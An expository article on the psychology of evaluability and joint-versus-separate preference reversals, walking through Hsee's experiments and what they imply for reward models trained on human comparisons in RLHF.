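# Evaluability effects on self-reported values, and learning human values from reports

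## Preference reports and the learning of values

People often give little weight to a feature they care about when they cannot tell whether a given amount of it is good or bad. Psychologists call the ease of making that judgment *evaluability*. They call the features on which options differ, such as price, length or number of lives saved, *attributes*. Evaluability matters to anyone who infers people's values from their answers, as market researchers and governments have long done with surveys and AI developers now do when they train systems on human judgments.

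The standard demonstration concerns two second-hand music dictionaries. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 unpaid students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors looking for a dictionary in a used book store and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. Hsee assigned the students at random to three groups. One group saw both dictionaries and put a price on each. Another saw only A and another only B, and Hsee told these students that the store had just one music dictionary. All three groups answered in the same terms, with their *willingness to pay*, the highest price a person says they would pay for something. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, gives the average prices:

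| | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A: 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Dictionary B: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |

The students valued B at $8 more than A when the books were shown side by side, but valued A at $4 more than B when each was shown alone. This is a *preference reversal*. The books and the question stayed the same, but the order of the prices depended on whether a second book was in view.

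Hsee's tests found a clear difference when students saw the books side by side (p < .001), but the difference between the groups that saw one book was weak (p = .1) and would not pass the usual threshold. The evidence is strong that the gap between the books changed, by about $12 from one condition to the other (p < .001). *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) called the lone price of A "much higher", which is more than the test supports. No individual student changed their mind, because the students who saw one dictionary never ranked anything. The reversal is between the averages of different groups.

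The study makes it hard to believe that the students were indifferent to the number of entries. When students from the same pool could compare the two dictionaries, they said they would pay more for the one with more entries, despite its torn cover. Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but can easily tell that a torn cover is bad. The prices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their close replication of related experiments from 1998 as mostly successful.

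### Kinds of report

The dictionary prices are *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. *Revealed preferences* are what an observer infers from people's choices, such as buying the dictionary with the torn cover. Stated preferences come in several forms, which differ in how much they help a person evaluate an unfamiliar attribute.

In a rating, a person scores one option, say from 1 to 5. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a rating with two levels. The rater usually sees no other option, like the student with a single dictionary. Someone pricing a single item is in the same position, with money as the scale. In an *importance rating*, there are no options to score. The person says on a numerical scale how important honesty or brevity is to them, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. A written instruction such as "keep your answers short" specifies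 an attribute and a direction, but not how short the answers should be.

In a comparison, a person sees two or more options and says which is better. Comparisons are hard to classify as stated or revealed preferences, because the person makes a choice but need not live with it. For example, someone who chooses between two draft cover letters on a labeling site will not send either one.

AI developers collect several of these forms. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes some of the interfaces. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic had people compare two answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, allowed ties. Other products collect only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces each to a chosen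 and a rejected answer, and stores the ratings separately.

There are respectable arguments for both comparisons and ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, favors comparisons because people often find comparing options easier than assigning a number, and do it more reliably. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) argues for ratings because a two-way comparison yields a single bit of information, while a rating can also convey how good something is in absolute terms. Both arguments are about how much a developer learns per question, but the two formats can also put the same options in opposite orders, as with the dictionaries.

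### From judgments to a reward

*Value learning* means inferring what people want from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the reason for learning values: they are too complex to write down as simple rules. They outline an alternative, which is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and then optimize the AI system to do well by that model.

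Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this type. It has three steps:

1. People judge outputs. Typically an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to these judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts it until the responses people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.
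3. Developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

In the third step, the reward model's score replaces the annotators' judgments. The language model produces responses that no annotator has seen, and training encourages the ones the reward model scores higher. A mistake in the second step therefore carries over into the language model's training.

The formula that usually connects the judgments to the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

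P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should choose A. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Fitting a reward model runs the calculation backward. If 73 annotators in 100 chose A, the difference that fits best is the logarithm of 73/27, which is close to 1. Real datasets seldom have a hundred votes on one pair, so training finds the rewards that make the whole collection of recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

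The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so a raw reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The difference represents both how much better A is and how reliably people pick it. If annotators split 55 to 45, the fitted difference is about 0.2, and the model rates the responses as nearly equal in value. They may be, but Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a weak preference signal can also come from a distinction that is hard to detect, and that the standard model conflates the two cases.

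The reward is also a single number. Lambert notes that it has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with any influence the framing of the comparison had on the annotator. The usual justification for this comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings never run in a circle, then one utility function can represent them. Lambert thinks essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and can run in circles.

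In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the RLHF pipeline: each annotator has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think these assumptions are a fair approximation for many tasks, particularly those where one response is clearly better, but doubtful when the question is unfamiliar or depends on contested values.

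### Procedure invariance

The dictionary example casts doubt on what decision theory calls *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference order. Slovic pairs it with *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should also yield the same order, and explains that without both, nobody can represent a person's preferences as utility maximization.

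A utility function gives each option one number. If people rank A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked in an equivalent way, no utility function can fit both answers, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than B's.

Psychologists had known since the early 1970s that procedure invariance fails, mostly from experiments with gambles. People would choose one gamble over another and then set a higher selling price on the one they had turned down. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes two things that can vary in such experiments. The *evaluation scale* is the kind of answer people give, such as a choice or a price. The *evaluation mode* is whether they see the options together (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*). The gamble experiments changed the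 scale, while the dictionary study changed only the mode, so a developer cannot avoid preference reversals just by sticking to one type of answer.

A reward model has the same limitation as a utility function, because it also gives each option one number. If a developer learned rewards for the two dictionaries from the side-by-side prices, B would get the higher reward, but if they used the prices people gave when they saw only one dictionary, A would. Pooling the two sets of answers would produce a compromise. Which dictionary got the higher reward would then depend partly on how many answers of each type the developer had collected, which has nothing to do with what anyone wants from a dictionary.

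Using only one type of answer hides the conflict, which is arguably worse. Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons they held back from training. Those comparisons come from the same interface as the training data, so a model can do very well on them and still have learned a ranking that another fair way of asking would reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking at how the trained system behaves, which might catch the problem.

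Another reason the learner needs procedure invariance is that people rarely use a system under the conditions in which annotators judged it. Annotators compare two responses, while users normally read only one. This difference does no harm if the response that is better side by side is also better alone. If it isn't, someone has to decide which of the two rankings the system should follow, and collecting more comparisons will not settle that.

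One can object that the two procedures in the dictionary study were not equivalent. A student who sees both books learns that dictionaries with 20,000 entries exist, and a sensible buyer who learns this might well offer less for one with 10,000. On that reading, the students were consistent but knew different things when they answered. This is a reasonable objection to calling them irrational, but it does not help the learner much. A reward model receives the answers without a record of what each person knew, and it treats them all as measurements of the same quantity. The learner also has to assume that this quantity exists, which Slovic (1995) questioned in *The construction of preference* because of reversals like these.

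### Evaluability in writing on alignment

Evaluability entered this literature in 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, described the dictionary study on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He also described Hsee's finding that the giver of a $45 scarf seems more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, and suggested that gift buyers choose an expensive version of something cheap, because the recipient will not see the alternatives. The post does not discuss learning values from people's answers, and it mentions AI only in a joke that quirks like these are why nobody who appreciates human intelligence would want to build a human-like AI.

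Irving and Askell took up that subject more generally twelve years later. They expected different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, producing better or worse answers, and they argued that only experiments could show which ways work better. They wanted many of those experiments to involve no machine learning, with people acting as the AI systems. They suggested that where people turn out to be bad at a certain type of question, researchers should switch to a wording that people answer more reliably.

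Ghafouri and colleagues have since applied the psychology of preference reversals to RLHF annotation, and argue that the field should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Few experiments on AI training data have yet varied evaluability by giving some annotators the means to judge an attribute and withholding it from others. Much of the case for extending Hsee's result from used books to chatbot answers therefore rests on analogy.

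## How people judge a single attribute

The music dictionaries differed in both size and condition, which makes it hard to see how the students judged either attribute. Hsee and colleagues begin their explanation with a simpler case, in which two business school applicants differ only in their scores on the GMAT, an admissions test. One scored 610 and the other 590. An admissions officer who has both files will favor the applicant with 610, and only needs to know that higher scores are better. If two officers each see a different file, the applicant with 610 may not get a better rating, because neither officer can judge a score without knowing something about GMAT scores in general.

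This background knowledge, called *evaluability information*, includes the average score, the best and worst possible scores, and how scores are distributed. The *evaluation function* is the curve that links an attribute's level, here the score, to how good people judge it to be. Hsee and colleagues' central claim is that when people see one option at a time, their evaluability information determines the curve's shape.

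### Three shapes of the evaluation function

Suppose the officers know only that higher GMAT scores are better. They can't tell whether 610 is good or bad. Hsee and colleagues assume they will rate it as neutral on average, though individual ratings may vary a lot. The same goes for 590 or any other score, so the function is a flat line.

If the officers learn the average score, they can treat it as the neutral point. Scores above it then look good and scores below it look bad, so the function becomes a step. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and get similar ratings. If it is 600, one looks good and the other looks bad, although they are only 20 points apart.

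Officers who know the best and worst scores can place any score between the two, and the function then rises steadily. The simplest formula for this is:

judged quality = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

If scores run from 550 to 650, the formula gives 0.60 for the applicant with 610 and 0.40 for the one with 590. If they run from 400 to 800, it gives 0.525 and 0.475. The 20-point gap is a fifth of the narrow range and a twentieth of the wide one, so the ratings should be further apart when the range is narrow.

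Hsee and colleagues expect real curves to be less tidy, because people guess at what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of the GMAT will suspect that a score of zero is bad, so the line is seldom perfectly flat. Someone who knows only that the average is 600 will probably guess that 601 is hardly better and 700 much better, which turns the step into an S-shaped curve. Even people who know the range may treat its midpoint as the average, which makes the curve steepest around the middle.

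### The test-score study

Hsee and colleagues tested these predictions on 294 students at a large university in the American Midwest. Each student imagined working in an admissions office and rated one applicant, a foreign student named Jane who had taken an Academic Potential Exam in her own country. The students read that the exam was a good measure of a person's potential to succeed in college and that higher scores were better.

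There were twelve versions of the questionnaire, with about 25 students for each. Jane's score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students read that they had no idea of the average, best or worst score. Others learned that the average was 1,250, but not the best or worst. The rest learned that the best score was 1,400 and the worst 1,100, but not the average. All of them rated Jane's potential to succeed in college from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). These were the mean ratings:

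| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | Average rise per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 | 0.24 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 | 0.76 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 | 1.75 |

The last column shows the slope, which is the difference between the ratings for 1,400 and 1,100, divided by three. The slope was about seven times as steep for students who knew the range as for students who knew nothing about the distribution.

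Students who were given no information did not rate any two scores significantly differently. Their ratings did rise slightly with the score, and Hsee and colleagues suspect that the students drew on what they knew of other tests. With only 25 students per version, the study could easily have missed a gentle slope, so it is more accurate to call the ratings nearly flat than flat.

Among students who knew the average was 1,250, about three quarters of the total rise in ratings came between 1,200 and 1,300. Their ratings of 1,100 and 1,200 did not differ significantly, nor did their ratings of 1,300 and 1,400, so the pattern was close to the predicted step.

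Students who knew the range gave every score a significantly different rating. Their curve was also nonlinear, rising by 0.94, then 2.54, then 1.78. They used only about half of the scale, giving Jane a 3.04 with the worst possible score and an 8.30 with the best, perhaps because they doubted that one exam could determine how someone would do in college.

Information about the distribution of scores lowered the ratings of weak applicants and raised those of strong ones. Students who knew nothing about the distribution gave a score of 1,100 a rating of 5.13, while students who knew it was the worst possible score gave it 3.04. A score of 1,400 was rated 5.84 without the information and 8.30 with it.

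The flat ratings are quite sensible, because a student who has no idea whether 1,400 is a high score has little reason to rate Jane highly for it. The ratings don't show that the students thought exam scores were unimportant.

One weakness of the study is that the questionnaire told students they had no idea what a good score was, which may have nudged some of them toward the middle of the scale. In ordinary life nobody reminds people of what they don't know, so they may rely more on guesses.

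The study also doesn't show whether people judge a value by its rank among other values or by its position between the lowest and highest. *Evaluations are inherently comparative, but are compared to what?* (Jung, Critcher and Nelson, 2024) describes a theory called decision by sampling, in which a value seems large or small depending on its rank among the other values a person has in mind. Suppose a traveler has seen hotel rooms for $20, $25, $30, $40 and $200. A $50 room is expensive by rank, because only one of the others costs more, but cheap by range, because it is only a sixth of the way from the lowest price to the highest. The students had only the two ends of the range and no other scores to rank Jane's against, so their ratings can't show which method people prefer.

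### General evaluability theory

In 2010 Hsee and Jiao Zhang extended this work into *general evaluability theory*, an account of when people respond to differences in an attribute they care about. In this theory, their response depends on how much they know about the attribute, whether they see options together or separately, and whether they have an innate feel for the attribute, as they do for temperature.

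The test-score study illustrates the effect of knowledge. Because people know different things, an attribute can be easy for one person to evaluate and hard for another. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, give the example of screen size in high-resolution televisions. Most shoppers find it hard to judge because all of these televisions are very big, but someone who works in an electronics store may find it easy.

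People need very little knowledge to judge some attributes. An accountant either has a license or doesn't, and a vase is either broken or whole. Anyone who sees one of these levels knows what the other is and which is better. This may be why, according to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the attributes people can judge in isolation are often qualitative, while those that need a comparison are almost always quantitative. But numbers are not always hard to evaluate. Students, for example, can usually tell a good grade average at their own university from a bad one.

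The GMAT example shows the effect of evaluation mode, because officers who know almost nothing about the test can still rank two scores when they see both. Joint and separate evaluation are two ends of a continuum. Hsee and colleagues describe a home buyer who views houses one at a time but compares each with those she has already seen. Someone who rates a long series of items probably does the same, so they may have more information for judging later items than earlier ones.

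The best illustration of a natural scale is a telephone survey in 31 Chinese cities, which Hsee and three colleagues published in 2009 and Tu and Hsee summarize. In winter, interviewers asked residents for their current room temperature, the value of their jewelry, and how happy they were with each. Within most cities, people with warmer rooms were happier with their temperature, and people with more valuable jewelry were happier with their jewelry.

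When the researchers compared cities, residents of cities with warmer rooms were happier with their room temperature, but residents of cities with more valuable jewelry were no happier with their jewelry. The researchers reasoned that people mostly compare themselves with others in the same city. If satisfaction with jewelry depends on having more than one's neighbors, it won't rise when everyone in the city has more, whereas a cold room is unpleasant whatever the neighbors' rooms are like.

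Tu and Hsee attribute the difference to evolution. They argue that people have a stable, hard-wired scale for things that mattered early in human history, such as warmth, but need outside reference points to judge things like diamonds. The survey is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because cities with warmer rooms may differ in other ways and all the data were self-reported. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that people rely less on comparison to judge warmth than to judge jewelry.

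The three factors can partly substitute for one another. Hsee and colleagues argue that seeing options side by side helps much more with attributes that are hard to evaluate than with ones people can already judge. They also cite a 1991 experiment by Beattie and Baron, in which changing the range affected people's evaluations only when the items were unfamiliar. People should therefore be least sensitive to an attribute when they see one option, know little about the attribute and have no natural feeling for its levels, as when a student looked at a single music dictionary with 20,000 entries.

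An earlier account seems to give feeling the opposite role. *When Is More Better?* (2005) also lists evaluability and evaluation mode, but its other factor is whether people arrive at a value by feeling or by calculation, and it links feeling to *lower* sensitivity to amounts. The two accounts are compatible if the effect of feeling depends on what the feeling responds to. People feel more discomfort as a room gets colder, but they may not feel more pity when more animals are injured. This is one possible explanation for *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to give nearly the same value to very different amounts of a good.

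### Other reasons an attribute gets little weight

Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveler who learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50 a night. The traveler knows what $50 is worth but can't say whether the price is good without knowing what hotels there usually charge. An attribute can therefore be hard to evaluate even when people know its precise level and understand what it means.

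If the hotel hid its price until checkout, the traveler would have a different problem. The price would be unobservable, so knowing the local average would not help until the traveler saw the bill. The number of entries in the music dictionaries was observable but hard to judge.

Sometimes people see a number without knowing what it measures. In another experiment by Hsee, 98 students priced televisions whose tags carried a "Clarity" rating of 90 or 40 and a "Warranty" rating of 9 or 18. At first they knew only that higher numbers were better. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months, assuming this would make it easier to judge. Most people have some sense of whether nine months is a short warranty, but the students still didn't know what a clarity rating of 90 measured.

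A traveler whose employer pays for the room may not care about the price. This traveler's evaluation function is flat too, so ratings alone will not distinguish them from a traveler who cares about the price but can't judge it. Telling both travelers that similar rooms nearby cost between $80 and $200 can reveal the difference. The one who cares should then rate the $50 room more highly, while the other's rating should stay the same. The students in the test-score study responded like the traveler who cares, since their ratings spread out once they knew the range.

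That result does not show how often indifference is the true explanation outside the laboratory. Hsee and colleagues limit their theory to attributes that people care about. They also assume that people know which direction is better, and that more is either always better or always worse. Even temperature meets the last condition only within a certain range, since warming a room eventually stops improving it.

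Philosophers use the term *transformative decisions* for major life choices, such as becoming a parent, that change a person's life in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) argues that people may give little weight to what the new life would be like because it is hard to evaluate in advance, even if they care about it very much. The article presents experimental results in support.

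Finally, the traveler might use the price to guess how comfortable the room is. The price would then be a *proxy*, an indirect measure of something the person ultimately cares about. Hsee and colleagues' example is cholesterol as a proxy for health. Someone who knows the normal range may find a cholesterol reading easier to judge than health itself, but someone who doesn't may be unable to tell whether the reading is good or bad. Being a proxy therefore doesn't determine how easy an attribute is to evaluate.

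The two questions interact when people judge charities. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* compares a charity's overhead ratio, a measure of its administration costs, with its cost-effectiveness. The article assumes that most people find the overhead ratio easier to evaluate because they have no reference point for cost-effectiveness. A donor who takes low overhead as a sign that a charity does a lot of good is relying on a proxy, and may feel sure of the judgment. Learning the average overhead ratio would help this donor judge overhead, but would not show how much good the charity does.

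### Measuring evaluability directly

In two of his 1996 experiments, Hsee asked participants how well they could evaluate each attribute, whereas researchers often just assume that one is harder to evaluate than another. In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. After naming a salary for a single candidate, they rated whether they had "any idea how good" the candidate's grade average was, on a four-point scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"). They answered a similar question about the number of KY programs the candidate had written. The mean rating was 3.7 for the grade average, which came from the students' own university, and 2.1 for the number of programs.

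The other experiment tested whether information would change these answers. It involved 202 students and two compact disc players that differed in disc capacity and sound distortion. Students who saw one player and learned only that less distortion was better gave a mean answer of 1.98 for distortion. The mean was 2.53 among those who also learned that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Neither group received extra information about disc capacity, and the means for it were almost identical, at 3.25 and 3.22. The answers thus changed mainly with the relevant information. A mean of 2.53 is close to the middle of the scale, so many students were still unsure, but knowing the range was enough to remove a preference reversal between the players.

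The wording of the questions varied. Hsee asked how *good* a grade average or a distortion rating was, but how *experienced* the candidate was with KY and how *large* a disc capacity was. A person can know that 20 discs is a lot without knowing whether that capacity is worth having. The students also answered these questions after naming a price or salary, which may have affected how much they thought they knew.

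The four-point scale measures people's confidence in their judgment, which may be misplaced. Someone with a clear but mistaken idea of what counts as a good grade average would still choose 4. The scale is therefore more useful for explaining why people gave an attribute little weight than for checking whether they judged it correctly. The same limit applies if researchers use the scale to decide how much weight to give a report.

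The spread of people's ratings could be a second measure. Hsee suggested that people might judge hard-to-evaluate attributes with more uncertainty, and cited work from 1992 in which adjectives had less influence on impressions when people were unsure how to evaluate them. Ratings can also average out to a flat line when people disagree strongly. If half the raters consider long answers excellent and the other half consider them terrible, the mean will look neutral, but every rater could truthfully report having a clear idea of how good a long answer is. Asking raters whether they have a clear idea would distinguish this disagreement from ignorance.

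A single evaluability score for an attribute can also hide differences between its levels. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports a study in which participants rated the need of charitable projects at different distances from their fundraising goals, and how easy that need was to evaluate. Participants found the need of the project farthest from its goal about equally easy to evaluate whether they saw the projects together (4.52) or separately (4.65). They found the need of the project closest to its goal easier to evaluate when they saw the projects together (4.95 against 4.41, p = .02).

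Ratings of need followed the same pattern. The project farthest from its goal scored 5.92 in joint evaluation and 5.84 in separate evaluation, while the one closest to its goal scored 4.70 in joint evaluation and 5.59 in separate evaluation. Comparison hardly affected how people judged the neediest project, but it made the least needy one look much less needy.

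## Why preferences reverse between joint and separate evaluation

Suppose one option is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate, and another is better on an attribute that is easy to evaluate. Hsee and colleagues call the first option J, because people tend to favor it in joint evaluation, and the second S, because people tend to favor it in separate evaluation. Of the two music dictionaries, J has more entries and S has the intact cover.

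When people see one option at a time, the hard attribute affects their ratings of J and S about equally, because few people can tell a good level from a bad one. S then gets the higher rating because it is better on the easy attribute. When people see both options, they can see that J is better on the hard attribute and by how much, so they give that attribute more weight. The easy attribute gains less weight from the comparison because people could already judge it.

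A little algebra shows when this produces a reversal. Let H be the value people place on J's advantage on the hard attribute when they can compare the options, and let E be the value they place on S's advantage on the easy one. Let k be the fraction of H that still affects people's answers when they see only one option. If E is the same in both modes, then:

- Joint evaluation: value of J − value of S = H − E
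- Separate evaluation: value of J − value of S = kH − E

Preferences can reverse when option J is better on an attribute that is hard to judge alone and option S is better on one that is easy to judge. In a direct comparison, J's advantage counts for H, which depends on its size and importance, and S's advantage counts for E. When people see one option alone, they notice only a fraction k of J's advantage, so it counts for kH. Preferences therefore reverse when H is greater than E but kH is less than E. If H is less than E, S wins in both modes, and seeing the options together only narrows its lead.

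The hypothesis also predicts that any reversal will go from preferring J in joint evaluation to preferring S in separate evaluation. A reversal in the other direction would be evidence against it, provided the researcher had established beforehand which attribute was harder to evaluate.

### Programmers' salaries

The programmer study was Hsee's first test of this prediction. One candidate had written 70 programs in the KY language in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. By the students' own ratings, grades were much easier to judge than KY experience, so the candidate with 70 programs was J. These were the average salaries they offered:

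| | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| J: 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| S: 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Students gave J a salary $2,000 higher than S's when they saw both candidates and $5,900 lower when each student saw only one. If experience had no effect on the separate salaries (k = 0), H would be $7,900 and E would be $5,900. The evidence was strong for the reversal (p < .001) and for the preference for S in separate evaluation, but weak for the preference for J in joint evaluation (p = .1).

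Most of the change was in J's salary, which was $6,400 higher when students could also see S. S's salary was only $1,500 lower when they could also see J. This makes sense if students couldn't tell that 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10.

In the dictionary study, the hard-to-evaluate attribute was a number and the easy one was whether the dictionary was damaged, so people might just have responded differently to numbers. The programmer study rules this out, because both attributes were numbers. But grades and programming experience differ in other ways too. For example, students may think about grades more often or trust them more. To show that evaluability causes the reversal, a researcher has to change only how easily people can evaluate an attribute.

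### Adding and removing the reversal

Hsee did this with the two compact disc players. Player J held 5 discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003%. Player S held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion was better, and some also knew the usual range, from 0.002% to 0.012%. These were the average prices they were willing to pay:

| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | J: 5 discs, 0.003% | S: 20 discs, 0.01% | J minus S |
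|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 | +$24 |
| Less is better | Alone | $212 | $256 | −$44 |
| Less is better, and the range | Side by side | $222 | $186 | +$36 |
| Less is better, and the range | Alone | $222 | $177 | +$45 |

When the students didn't know the range, their preferences reversed between joint and separate evaluation (p < .01). When they knew it, they priced J higher in both modes (p < .01 in each). In the algebra above, learning the range raised k from a low value to about 1.

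This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because the players, the attributes and the question stayed the same. Students were randomly assigned to learn the range or not. Among those who saw only one player, that single sentence changed which player got the higher price and raised their ratings of how well they could judge distortion.

Students who saw one player and knew the range produced the same order of prices as students who saw both. The second player seems to have mattered mainly because it gave students information. In *Rational Choice in Context*, Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) question the common assumption that people have the same information whichever options they see. If they don't, a reversal between groups need not mean that anyone reasoned badly.

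Learning the range lowered the separate price of S by $79 but raised that of J by only $10. S's distortion was about a fifth of the way from the worst figure to the best, and J's was nine tenths of the way. If students had treated both figures as neutral before learning the range, J should have gained about as much as S lost. They may instead have assumed that both players sounded good, because a hundredth of a percent seems tiny. In that case, students who learned the range could correct a mistaken guess about S.

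The study has weaknesses. The sentence about the range drew attention to distortion and may have hinted that it was important. Hsee asked students how well they could judge distortion, but not how much they cared about it. He tested for a reversal with and without the range, but did not report a test of whether the two results differed. Each of the six versions of the questionnaire had only about 34 students.

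The television experiment *created* a reversal. When students knew only that higher ratings were better, both clarity and warranty were hard to evaluate. The students gave the television with the clearer picture a higher average price in both modes, although the difference was not significant in separate evaluation. The hypothesis predicts this because, when people miss the same share of each option's advantage, the gap between the options shrinks but the same option stays ahead.

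After students learned that the warranty rating was in months, those who saw both televisions still paid more for the one with the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now paid more if it had the longer warranty. The change between joint and separate evaluation was significant (p < .01), but the preference for the longer warranty in separate evaluation was not (p = .12). The compact disc experiment is the better test because every student in the television experiment answered the two versions in the same order.

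### When one option is better in every way

Reversals also occur when one option seems plainly better. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. Vendor J put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty, while Vendor S put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim.

In another experiment, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. Set S had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. Set J had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 31 intact pieces, seven more than set S. These were the average prices:

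| | J, side by side | S, side by side | J, alone | S, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, amounts stated | $1.85 | $1.56 | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings only | $2.02 | $1.81 | $1.80 | $2.23 |
| Dinnerware | $32.03 | $29.70 | $23.25 | $32.69 |

Within each mode, the difference between J and S was statistically significant in all three experiments.

Hsee argues that people who can't judge an amount compare it with whatever reference is available. They compare ice cream with the size of its cup, and dinnerware with the number of pieces in the set. The amount of ice cream is hard to evaluate because few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can easily see whether the cup is full.

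The experiment with life-size drawings involved 98 students and gave no measurements. Vendor J's cup was exactly full, so the serving didn't look stingy, but students who saw only one serving still paid more for the smaller, overfilled one. Hsee expected the effect to be weaker among people in the ice cream business, who know what 7 ounces is worth, and when both cups were overfilled.

Students who saw one serving didn't know about the other, so the result doesn't show that they preferred less ice cream to more. Only the experimenter could tell that the group offered less was paying more.

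Some of these cases have another possible explanation. Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* reports four studies in which people seemed to average the parts of a bundle when they saw it alone and add them up when they saw it beside another. In one of their examples, adding a job at the Railway Credit Union to a résumé that lists a job at Goldman Sachs lowers the average but raises the total.

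Averaging fits the dinnerware result well, because broken saucers lower the average quality of the set. It also fits an example in Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), where people tend to value ten good baseball cards more than ten good cards plus three poor ones, unless they see the two packages together. Averaging doesn't explain the ice cream result, since every ounce in the cup is the same. Telling people what an intact piece usually costs could help separate the two explanations for the dinnerware result. This should shrink the effect if people can't judge the number of pieces, but matter much less if they are averaging.

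### Options from different categories

Some reversals involve options that have no obvious attribute in common. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade on two public problems, multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. When people saw both problems, they considered the cancer more important and expected more satisfaction from contributing money to fight it. When they saw only one, cyanide fishing received higher ratings on both measures.

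To explain this, Hsee and colleagues draw on *norm theory*, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, a person who judges something in isolation thinks of its category and compares it with a typical member. Multiple myeloma seems minor for a human health problem, while cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological one. People find it easier to rank either problem within its category than to say how important it is in absolute terms, so they judge it against the category, as they judged the ice cream against its cup. When people see both problems, they compare them directly, and most put human health first.

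The scarf and coat example works similarly. In Hsee's experiment, 83 students imagined receiving either the scarf or the coat from a friend. They learned that the store's scarves cost between $5 and $50 and its coats between $50 and $500. The $45 scarf was about nine tenths of the way up its price range, while the $55 coat was only a hundredth of the way up. Students rated the scarf giver as more generous (5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6) than the coat giver (5.00).

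The students in this experiment knew the price ranges, but this didn't help them recognize the more expensive gift. Knowing the range had helped with the compact disc players because everyone judged distortion against the same range. Here each gift had its own range, so a scarf near the top of its range could be rated above a coat near the bottom of its range.

The category explanation has weaker support than the explanation for trade-offs, because Hsee and colleagues applied it after researchers had found the reversals. In a 1993 study by Irwin and three colleagues, most people would pay more for adding a video recorder to their television than for cleaner air in Denver when they priced each improvement separately, but people who had to choose between the two overwhelmingly preferred cleaner air. One alternative explanation, which Hsee and colleagues suggest, is that people may have felt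 it was selfish to choose a small benefit for themselves over cleaner air for a whole city. The study also changed both the evaluation mode (separate or joint) and the type of answer (a price or a choice), so it can't show which change caused the reversal.

### Replications

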